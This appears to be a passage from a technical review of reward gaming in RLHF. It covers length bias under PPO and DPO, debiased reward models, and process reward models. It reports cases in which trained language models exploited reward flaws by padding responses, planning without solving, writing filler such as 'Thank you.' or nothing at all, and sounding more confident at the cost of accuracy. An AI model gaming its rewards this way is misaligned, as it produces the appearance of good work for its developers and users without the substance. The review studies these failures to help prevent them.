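All these runs applied the score at the end token and the KL penalty at every token. Because this arrangement never changed, it cannot explain why responses grew with one reward model and shrank with another. It could still have affected how much they grew, but no run tested this.

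### Runs that changed the granularity

*ODIN* (2024) came closer to a test by using two algorithms. It describes a reward model with two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Both help predict preferences during reward training, but only the second supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

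The researchers trained Vicuna-7B against this reward with PPO and with ReMax, which has no value model. ReMax scores a whole response against the policy's most likely response to the same prompt and applies the difference to every token. It also subtracts the KL penalty as one sum for the whole response. Under both algorithms, removing the length signal raised judged quality at a given length. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model's preference for length without per-token values or a per-token penalty. The comparison does not show whether PPO makes the problem worse, because the two algorithms differ in several ways.

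Ratings by eight college students supported the result. Comparing responses of similar average length, they preferred those from *ODIN* policies to those from policies trained with the ordinary reward, by a wider margin as length increased. This preference is relevant to the question of gaming because the responses were similar in length.

In *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), changing the granularity of the reward itself did change response length. When each token received a separate reward, responses grew without control. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, whether or not it improved the response, and the end token received no distinctive reward. Giving a single score for the whole response at the end token stopped the growth.

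In this case, the token-level reward caused the problem even though it matched the regularizer's granularity, and switching to a supposedly mismatched reward fixed it. The fix probably worked because the total reward no longer grew with each added token, not because the reward came at the end. Without discounting, moving the same sum of token rewards to the end would leave every response's total unchanged. Rewarding the change in a score at each step, instead of its level, similarly removes the incentive to add filler steps.

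Finer rewards do not always make responses longer. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compared PPO with rewards for tokens, short segments, sentences and whole responses, and reports that the segment version improved training without length gaming. It also tested scoring segments with a whole-response reward model and scoring whole responses with a segment reward model. The paper concludes that a reward model should be trained on the same unit it scores. This sensible rule concerns whether a reward model gives meaningful scores to fragments it never saw in training. It does not imply that a sound whole-response score becomes exploitable when PPO applies it to tokens.

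*S2T-RLHF*, which proposes dividing the score among sentences and tokens, takes the opposite view. It argues that a whole-response score can itself introduce length bias, because longer sentences contain more tokens and so have more influence on the update. But that influence does not necessarily favor length, since a long sentence in a badly scored response is also pushed down more. The paper presents the claim as a reason for its design, not as a measured result.

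### Length-debiased reward models since 2025

Later work has mostly accepted that the reward model is the source and tried to correct it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that a uniform correction goes too far, because people want long responses to some questions and short ones to others. Their reward model, ALBM, adds a third output to the two in *ODIN*, which uses the prompt to set how much length should count.

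Each run trained Vicuna-7B on WebGPT with PPO, using a different reward model. GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with those of the policy trained with the standard reward model and judged each comparison a win, loss or tie.

| Reward model | Average length | Wins (percent) | Losses (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 198 | 16 | 50 |
| Standard | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 | 45 |
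| ODIN | 206 | 28 | 31 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37 | 28 |

The same algorithm, with the same per-token penalty, produced average response lengths from 125 to 261 tokens. The policy with the shortest responses was not the best, so some of the extra length was useful. Bu and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that length gaming does not appear with every model and dataset.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses, changing either the length or the meaning while keeping the other the same. They classed a pair as biased if changing length alone reversed a reward model's preference often enough, and 47 percent of the pairs they tested met this criterion. They then trained reward models on the rewritten pairs and used them in PPO. The average response length was 2,061 before PPO, 2,048 after PPO with the biased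 reward model, and 1,072 and 1,118 with two corrected ones. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always lengthen responses. Perhaps it didn't here because the starting policy was already verbose.

In a comparison adjusted for length, the corrected policies had win rates of 36 and 37 percent, up from 19 percent for the biased policy. Brevity can't fully explain the improvement, since a policy trained with the researchers' own version of ODIN wrote equally short responses and won only 12 percent. It is hard to tell what else the corrected policies learned. All the reward models, corrected or not, scored between 48 and 51 percent on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

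Rewards from debiased models can still correlate with length. The best reward model in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had a correlation of 0.47 between reward and length, though some of that could be legitimate because longer responses are sometimes better. Fu and colleagues found that ODIN failed to stop reward gaming in their own PPO runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Bounding the reward worked. They passed the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score through the sigmoid function σ, which limits how much a policy can gain from any flaw in the reward model, whether or not it involves length.

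Recent reward models can also be biased against length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using short and padded versions of correct responses, about 171 and 477 words long respectively. An older model favored the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong response to a long correct one. PPO against such a model would favor brevity at the expense of accuracy, with no change in granularity.

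*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration that length follows the reward, using mathematics training. A fixed value model gave each response one score, and the researchers subtracted an estimate of the model's length bias. They compared four runs, varying only how much of this estimate they subtracted.

| Strength of the correction | Change in response length |
|---|---|
| None | −35.2% |
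| Weaker partial | −4.2% |
| Stronger partial | +12.8% |
| Full | +33.6% |

The uncorrected score favored short responses, and the policy's responses became shorter. With the full correction, they became longer. The researchers regard both changes as exploitation of the reward, since neither made responses more correct. A fixed granularity cannot explain why responses became shorter in one run and longer in another.

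Length growth is still a problem outside PPO. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a test of chat quality, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the reward to discourage excess length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the test score from 77.2 to 92.8. The first result alone does not identify the cause of the growth, because GRPO's averaging rule can also affect length. The second shows that the policy could improve greatly without the extra text. Length bias also arises in direct preference optimization, which trains no separate reward model.

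### When correcting length moves the problem

Shorter responses do not prove that a model has stopped gaming the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

| | No charge | Strongest charge |
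|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused these changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models also give higher scores to confident wording, so once longer responses were penalized, the policy learned to gain reward by sounding more confident instead.

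The usual tests of a corrected reward model provably cannot detect whether a policy trained on it will exploit another bias or be overcorrected. These tests score a fixed collection of responses, but the effect of a correction depends on the responses the policy writes after training. The proof constructs four starting policies for which the same correction gives identical test results, even when the tester knows the true reward. After training, one policy improves without exploiting another bias, one improves while exploiting another bias, one exploits another bias and gets worse, and one is overcorrected. Measuring true quality and the other biases in the trained policies' own responses would distinguish these outcomes. The same work surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to do so.

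Measuring length bias on a fixed collection of responses can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled responses to all prompts, a published correction for length bias cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones that compete during training, four of the five corrected models favored shorter text, and in three of those four the new bias was stronger than the original.

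The training result may have a simpler explanation. Expressing doubt takes tokens, and so does the reasoning that leads to a correct fact, so a per-token penalty could remove both without the policy having learned to raise its reward by sounding confident. The rise in confidence, from 0.80 to 0.84, is small next to the fall in accuracy. One could test between the two explanations by comparing responses that match in length and content but differ in how confident they sound, and checking whether the reward model scores the confident ones higher by enough to account for the change.

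## Length bias in models trained by direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or value model, and without sampling responses during training. Models trained this way still often write longer responses. The preference data may be responsible, as they often are in PPO. The other possible cause is that DPO scores a response by summing, over all its tokens, the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

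### A reward made of log-ratios

DPO dates from 2023 and starts from π*, the best policy for the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. A preference label compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels, and a developer can train the policy as if it were the reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

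−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the response's implicit reward. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 4 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one gives implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.6. The loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the preferred response one point higher.

That derivation treats a response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach the same loss token by token. Suppose each token has its own reward r_t, and people prefer the response with the larger total. For the best policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals r_t plus the change in V*, the best value achievable from that point. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, leaving

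r_1 + … + r_T = V*(x) + β (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_T).

The starting value V*(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels too, leaving exactly the loss above. If a policy fits the preferences perfectly, a label on the whole response does not conflict with log-ratios on its tokens.

### What the derivation proves about single tokens

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward function, up to potential-based shaping. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping produce the same preferences between whole responses. Suppose a summary loses one point for stating the wrong salary. Whether the point is deducted at the wrong number or at the end token, the best policy is the same, and its log-ratio drops at the wrong number because nothing written later can repair the mistake. A perfectly fitted log-ratio therefore shows where a response's prospects changed,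 not where the reward was assigned.

In practice, DPO trains on a limited set of pairs, and its loss depends only on the total log-ratio of each response. In a 20-token response with one wrong number, a log-ratio of −2 on that number alone fits the pair exactly as well as −0.1 on each token. The other training pairs and the way the network generalizes determine which of the two it learns.

Rafailov and colleagues present evidence, which they describe as qualitative, that DPO learns to split the reward sensibly among tokens. They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. When they colored each token by its implicit reward, the false details stood out, while the other tokens changed little. However, they inserted the errors by hand, and the errors are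 also the most surprising words in the summary. The trained and reference policies both give such words low probabilities, so a small change in either probability can produce a large log-ratio. A stronger test would score many responses with known errors and include words that are surprising but correct.

Token rewards measured at one checkpoint could look quite different at another. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked the implicit rewards of single tokens through a DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewards fluctuated more where the reference policy was less certain about the next token (a rank correlation of 0.86). Only 56 percent of the tokens with the strongest rewards early in training were still among the strongest at the end.

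### Why a sum can favor length

Suppose β is 0.1 and every token has a log-ratio of 0.05. A response of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.5, and one of 300 tokens has 1.5. If the two formed a preference pair, DPO would predict that people choose the longer one 73 percent of the time, even if its extra 200 tokens were padding.

The effect on training is less obvious. DPO multiplies each pair's update by σ(−m), where m is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Suppose the model overestimates the longer response's reward, putting it 1 above the shorter one's. If people preferred the longer response, m is 1 and the weight is 0.27. If they preferred the shorter one, m is −1 and the weight is 0.73, so DPO gives more weight to pairs that correct the error than to pairs that reinforce it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of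 Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that overestimated rewards contribute more to the update and so make models verbose. Their gradient formula gives such pairs a smaller weight, although a long preferred response has more tokens whose probabilities the update pushes up.

A more basic objection is that log-ratios can be negative. At −0.05 per token, the two responses would have implicit rewards of −0.5 and −1.5, and the sum would favor the short one. Length helps only when the log-ratios are positive on average, and that depends on who wrote the text:

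- for tokens that the policy samples, the average log-ratio at a position is KL(π‖π_ref), which is never negative;
- for tokens that the reference policy samples, it is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive.

In the earlier example, the policy gives token X a probability of 0.74 and the reference policy gives it 0.10. The average log-ratio is 1.16 for text generated by the policy and −0.92 for text generated by the reference policy.

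Rafailov and colleagues use the second fact to explain why preferred responses often become less probable during DPO training. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble the text it generates. In their summarization run, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the preferred responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero. The example with positive log-ratios therefore doesn't match the training data when the reference policy has been fine-tuned in the usual way.

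Direct preference optimization implicitly scores a response by summing over its tokens, which may explain the length bias in what the trained policy writes. If the policy has drifted slightly from the reference model at every token, its longer responses accumulate more implicit reward. With a perfect fit, each total would equal the response's true reward minus the value of the prompt, regardless of the number of tokens, so the summing favors length only through errors in the fit.

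### Length in trained policies

Park, Ermon and colleagues made the first detailed study of length in DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They trained Pythia-2.8B on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in Reddit summaries, but the trained policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer responses.

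Length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward on the preference data, but 30 to 46 percent of it on the policies' own responses. Park and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward develops a length bias on unfamiliar text and that the policy exploits it.

The change in the log-ratios' average sign may explain the correlation more simply. Any policy that drifts a little at every token will show this pattern on its own responses, even if the drift is harmless. The correlation also appeared in runs where a length penalty kept responses close to their original length, so it can't by itself explain why other runs became verbose.

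Their evidence that the extra length was unnecessary is stronger. In a training run on conversations, responses nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, and afterwards only length and divergence kept rising. A run with a length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, at almost half the length and less than 40 percent of the divergence. This result is more convincing because GPT-4 tends to favor long responses.

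The growth in response length under DPO comes from how the policy generalizes from the fixed preference pairs. It is not specification gaming in the strict sense, because the loss covers only those pairs and the policy can't lower it by writing longer responses of its own. Gaming becomes possible once a process searches for or rewards high-scoring responses.

### Search and self-labeling

Beam search, one such process, extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. Rafailov and colleagues show that for a perfectly fitted policy, this is equivalent to searching for responses that have a high reward and are probable under the reference policy. On Reddit summaries, keeping five candidates improved GPT-4 win rates by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, responses became much longer and won less often. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization of the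 learned reward.

The sum of implicit rewards can't be the direct cause, though, because the search ranks text by log-probability, which an added token can never raise. But an added token can hardly lower it either if the text is repetitive and the policy is nearly certain what comes next. Some search software divides log-probability by length, which would favor such text.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using the implicit reward to label new training data. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from models already trained with DPO, then ran DPO again with the highest-reward response as the preferred one and the lowest-reward response as the rejected one. The preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, whereas the length difference was close to balanced in UltraFeedback,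 the preference data used to train the original models.

Chen and colleagues then subtracted α times a response's length from its implicit reward before choosing the pairs. They picked α to bring the average length gap as close to zero as possible, and α = 0.023 gave a gap of −21 characters. The table shows the effect on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, after one further round of DPO. The length-controlled win rate is AlpacaEval 2's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, statistically adjusted for length.

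| Training pairs | α | Average length | Win rate (percent) | Length-controlled win rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra round | – | – | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| New pairs | 0 | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| New pairs | 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| New pairs | 0.046 | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Half new, half original | 0 | 2,600 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Half new, half original | 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
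| Half new, half original | 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8 | 14.9 |

When training used only new pairs and no length term, the ordinary win rate rose by 4.7 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.6, so most of the apparent progress came from length. This is the clearest sign of gaming in the DPO experiments, because training in this setup rewards whatever the implicit reward scores too highly. Too large a length correction also hurt performance, so some of the added length was useful.

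The implicit reward was still informative. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of 500 pairs of the model's own responses, compared with 62.4 percent for a separate reward model trained on the same preferences. GPT-4o may also favor longer responses, so agreement alone doesn't show that the implicit reward measured quality.

### Changing how the tokens add up

One repair from 2024, the length term of Park and colleagues, keeps DPO's sum of token log-ratios but changes the objective. They rederive DPO for a policy that should maximize the reward minus α times the length, which adds α(T_w − T_l) inside σ, where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred response is 200 tokens longer starts training with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, while one whose preferred response is 200 tokens shorter starts with 0.88. With strong length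 terms, low-β policies matched the lengths of high-β ones and had win rates nearly 20 percent higher on conversations and nearly 15 percent higher on summaries.

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, sums log-ratios over the same number of tokens in both responses. If one response has 300 tokens and the other 100, it draws 100 tokens at random from the longer one and adds up only their log-ratios. With an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token and β = 0.1, both responses then have an expected implicit reward of 0.5. However, the same 300-token response would have a reward of 1.5 when compared with one of equal length. Because a response no longer has a single reward, the derivation of DPO no longer applies.

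Averaging the log-ratios over tokens would also make the two responses comparable despite their different lengths. Lu and colleagues argue that sampling preserves variation between tokens that averaging hides. But in expectation, sampling gives each response's mean log-ratio times the length of the shorter response, so it is a noisy form of averaging. Any rule that fits rewards to average log-ratios also makes the policy's total log-ratio proportional to length, which creates the same length bias as dividing the KL penalty by length.

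SimPO (2024) goes further by averaging the response's token log-probabilities and dropping the reference policy. TDPO (2024) keeps the sum and the reference policy but adds terms that control KL(π_ref‖π) at every token. Lu and colleagues tested these methods on two models, using UltraFeedback. Lengths are in tokens, and win rates are length-controlled.

| Method | Tulu2-13B: length | Tulu2-13B: win rate | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: length | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: win rate |
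|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| DPO with a length term | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
| DPO with rescaled averages | 283 | 14.5 | – | – |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |
| TDPO | 290 | 11.5 | 408 | 24.6 |

SamPO ranked first on both models, but its inventors ran the tests and kept nearly all training settings the same across methods. SimPO's results varied widely between models. It nearly tied for first on Llama but fell below the untrained model on Tulu, where its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was also 14 points below DPO's. On Pythia-2.8B, SimPO's conversational responses averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO, and sometimes consisted of little more than "Sure!" Because SimPO both divides by length and removes the reference policy, these results can't show which change caused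 the poor performance.

SamPO doesn't always shorten responses. On Pythia-2.8B, it cut conversational responses from 250 to 113 tokens but lengthened Reddit summaries from 54 to 70. In both cases, GPT-4 preferred SamPO's responses to the starting model's by a wider margin than it preferred DPO's. Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators judge a 72-billion-parameter model on reading, logic and role-play. The annotators found 78.2 percent of responses acceptable after SamPO, 72.0 percent after DPO and 70.0 percent before training with either method. This is useful evidence that SamPO improves quality, although the results don't include response lengths.

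Other groups ranked the methods differently. In *DPO Meets PPO*, with a Llama-3-8B base model, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 25.5%, TDPO 20.1%, DPO with a length term 18.3% and plain DPO 17.4%.

### Giving tokens different weights

Some methods replace the uniform sum with a weighted one. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) weights each sentence's log-ratios using scores from GPT-4, and compares equal numbers of sentences from the two responses. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its AlpacaEval 2 results were close to DPO's, with an average length of 1,884 instead of 1,883 and a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% instead of 31.7%.

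In the 2026 method Se-DPO, the weights come from the policy's own training. A small network assigns each token a weight based on the size of its implicit reward and the reference policy's uncertainty. A larger weight corresponds to a smaller KL penalty at that position. Zhao and colleagues rescale the weights to average 1 within each response, so the sum still grows with length, and the method is not primarily a repair for length bias.

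Their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also include TGDPO, a 2025 method that takes token-level guidance from another model:

| Method | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,837 | 40.8 | 38.2 |
| SimPO | 1,825 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| TGDPO | 1,882 | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Se-DPO | 2,215 | 50.6 | 47.4 |

Se-DPO's responses were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9 points in head-to-head chat comparisons after adjustment for length, so verbosity alone probably does not explain its gain. However, its score on MT-Bench, where a model rates each response individually, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. In a second run with different preference labels, its MT-Bench ratings were above 9 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics. These mixed results deserve a closer look with an independent measure of quality. On a smaller model, freezing the weights after a short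 warm-up removed most of the improvement, so continuing to update them seems to matter.

Position-specific weights have two theoretical drawbacks. The intermediate values no longer cancel between the two responses, so the loss is an approximation, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The network can also lower the loss by changing the weights, without improving the policy. Suppose two tokens in a preferred response have implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.1. Equal weights of 1 give a total of 0.2, while weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.4, although every probability is unchanged. Fixing the average weight prevents the network from inflating all weights together, but it can still shift weight from one token to another. Whether it does so enough to matter is untested.

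### DPO's token rewards inside PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization, the method introduced in *DPO Meets PPO*, uses a DPO model to give PPO a reward at every token. Each token receives 0.05 times the DPO model's log-ratio, minus the usual penalty for the new policy's drift. The end token also receives a score for the whole response from a small reward model. The paper includes this score partly because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses, which suggests that the token rewards alone don't control length reliably.

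The researchers then kept the rewards the same and changed only where PPO received them. The length-controlled win rate was 27.0 with a reward at each token, 23.8 with the rewards summed at the end of each sentence, and 21.1 with them summed at the end token. Ordinary PPO with a larger reward model scored 19.5. All three placements give each response the same total reward and therefore have the same optimal policy, so the differences reflect how well PPO learned. A likely reason for the ranking is that, with λ at 0.95, a reward at the end token barely reaches the early tokens.

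A fourth version gave the same token rewards but subtracted their total at the end token. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves only the small reward model's score in the total reward. This version did as well as the full method, at 27.5, so most of the benefit came from earlier feedback rather than from adding DPO's total to the response's reward. It should also be safer, because any preference for length in DPO's total cancels out, but the main results don't include response lengths, so they can't confirm this.

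### The sum or the preference data

Lu and colleagues ran the best experiment so far to try to separate the two causes. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B on each set with DPO and with SamPO, then averaged its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The model's average before this training was 49.7.

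| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Only the way of adding up tokens differs within each row, so the sum caused the drop to 40.6. On the test of instruction following, DPO's score fell to 6, while SamPO's was 34. A plausible reason is that a token's log probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. When the rejected responses are long, DPO can reduce the loss by making hundreds of tokens slightly less probable. Much of that text is ordinary language that the model needs, and SamPO counts fewer of its tokens.

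However, the experiment measured accuracy, not the length of the trained models' responses. It also used extreme data, and the two methods differed by less than a point with all pairs.

The data can't explain all of the length bias either. Park and colleagues saw response length double after training on pairs that differed in length by only a few tokens on average, and Chen and colleagues found a large length bias after training on nearly balanced data. An average gap near zero can still hide a preference for length on some kinds of prompts, so neither result fully rules out the data as a cause. The most helpful comparison would be between the implicit reward and the separate reward model that Chen and colleagues tested, since both learned from the same preferences. If the separate model, which doesn't sum over tokens, also picked much longer responses from the same 16, the data would be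 the likelier cause.

DPO's effect on length also depends on the starting model. With the same preference pairs and loss, DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B's responses by 42 percent and left Llama-3-8B-Instruct's unchanged. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's extensive earlier training, which already included DPO. Li and colleagues found that DPO made Qwen2-7B-Instruct's responses 7 percent longer and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 4 percent shorter on the same data, though they also trained the models to imitate preferred responses, which may have restrained both models. DPO summed token log-ratios in all these runs, so summing alone can't determine whether responses grow.

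## Training runs in which models gamed step rewards

Most of the training runs described so far gave one score per response, and many measured success with the same check that supplied the reward. Runs that reward individual reasoning steps are better for detecting specification gaming, because the share of correct final results is measured separately from the reward. In several of these runs, step rewards rose while the share of correct final results fell, which meets the strict test for specification gaming.

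### From step scores to a training signal

A process reward model splits a response into steps and scores each one. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that where to split is a design choice. Some developers have the policy mark its own steps, and others split wherever the policy was uncertain about the next token. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, split at blank lines. Because the policy writes the blank lines, it can change the number of steps without changing its reasoning.

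Cheng and colleagues built their process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a score. They trained it to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels covering 12,000 problems.

Process reward models first proved useful for choosing among finished responses. Given 1,024 responses to each competition problem, this model picked a correct one 62.6 percent of the time. The most common answer was correct 57.4 percent of the time, and a single attempt was correct 42.4 percent of the time. Developers who choose responses this way usually rank them by their lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can ruin a response.

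Training code usually places each step's score on the step's last token and credits every token with all the scores that follow, so training favors responses with a higher sum of step scores.

### Sum, mean, minimum and product

Suppose a response has four good steps that score 0.9 each and one wrong step that scores 0.2. The table compares it with a padded version and some other responses.

| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
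|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| The same with five filler steps at 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| One step at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The filler steps more than double the sum of the step rewards and raise their mean, even though the error remains. Only the minimum is unchanged by the filler. The product falls with every added step, so it penalizes good steps as well as filler, and one mediocre step scores higher than five good ones.

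Noise also biases the minimum toward short responses. If a process reward model randomly gives low scores to 5 percent of good steps, a flawless 10-step response has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one low score, and a flawless 20-step response has a 64 percent chance.

### Empty steps under a sum

In an early case, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The reward was a score for correct results plus the sum of the step scores. Responses grew longer and had many more steps, but final accuracy was lower than in a run that rewarded only correctness.

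In one response, the policy wrote steps that contained no mathematics, such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", and later wrote single words and an emoji. The response earned a return of 146.42, while the reward for a correct result is 1. The process reward model gave the planning steps between 0.93 and 0.98. These steps contain no errors, so a model trained to detect errors is unlikely to score them low. It gave the single words and the emoji only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score increases a summed return.

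Gao and colleagues confirmed the incentive without any training. They took correct responses and either added nonsense steps to the end or repeated a step from the middle. Total rewards rose far above the original responses' totals.

They tested two remedies, and both stabilized training. Delta rewards the difference between adjacent step scores, much as potential-based shaping does. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

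r = min(score − η, 0).

Most steps then receive zero reward, and poor ones reduce the total reward. Clip introduces its own bias against extra steps, since they can never raise the total and may lower it.

### Minimum-based credit in PURE

Cheng and colleagues proposed PURE, a method that trains on the minimum. Each step up to the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In practice they use a smooth version that multiplies each score r_i by a weight:

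r_i* = r_i exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. The rest of the training code, which adds up later scores, stays the same.

A real response to a problem about rotating a complex number illustrates the difference. The first three steps are planning, and the other six carry out the plan with mistakes. In this example, scores can be negative, the credits leave out the baseline and the KL penalty, and T is 1.

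| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Solving, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| Solving, error | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| Solving, error | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
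| Solving, error | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Although the process reward model detected the errors, summing the step rewards still encourages planning and discourages every attempt to solve the problem. Using the smooth minimum instead discourages all nine steps, and the first error most strongly.

When trained with the sum, the policy learned to plan without solving. One response to a trigonometry problem describes which identities to use in seven steps, each with a heading, but never substitutes a number. Runs with the sum collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 their average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 updates, and the best checkpoint scored 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on a checker alone.

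Both versions used the same process reward model, so this is good evidence that the aggregation rule matters. But summed credits are also many times larger, so they outweigh the KL penalty and any reward from a checker. A run that scaled the sums down would show how much of the collapse came from their size.

### One huge step and no steps at all

Cheng and colleagues also saw two kinds of failure in which responses had too few steps. One came from the first baseline they tried, which subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from the reward at every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total step reward of 0.5. At its opening tokens, a ten-step response has an advantage of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, while a one-step response has 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

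The policy learned to stop writing blank lines, so its whole response counted as one very long step. In the published example, it computes the median of a triangle in a single block of text and gets the wrong answer. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps fixed the problem.

Cheng and colleagues call this reward hacking, but by the definitions used here it is closer to optimization bias, because the two responses in the example have the same total reward and only the update favors the one with fewer steps. The bias would reverse in a group whose average step reward was negative, since each extra step would then raise the advantage.

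The other failure is clearly gaming. In every run that relied on the process reward model alone, the policy eventually wrote things like "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. In the plotted run, this happened at update 270, when the step reward rose and the share of correct results fell sharply. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores "Thank you." without any information about whether a solution follows.

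Scoring a response by its minimum step reward delayed gaming but also made this exploit attractive, because the minimum gives no credit for finishing. In the rotation example, stopping after the three planning steps would score 0.75, as high as many complete and correct responses would. Under the sum, a correct nine-step response would score far higher than the three planning steps alone.

### What a checker adds

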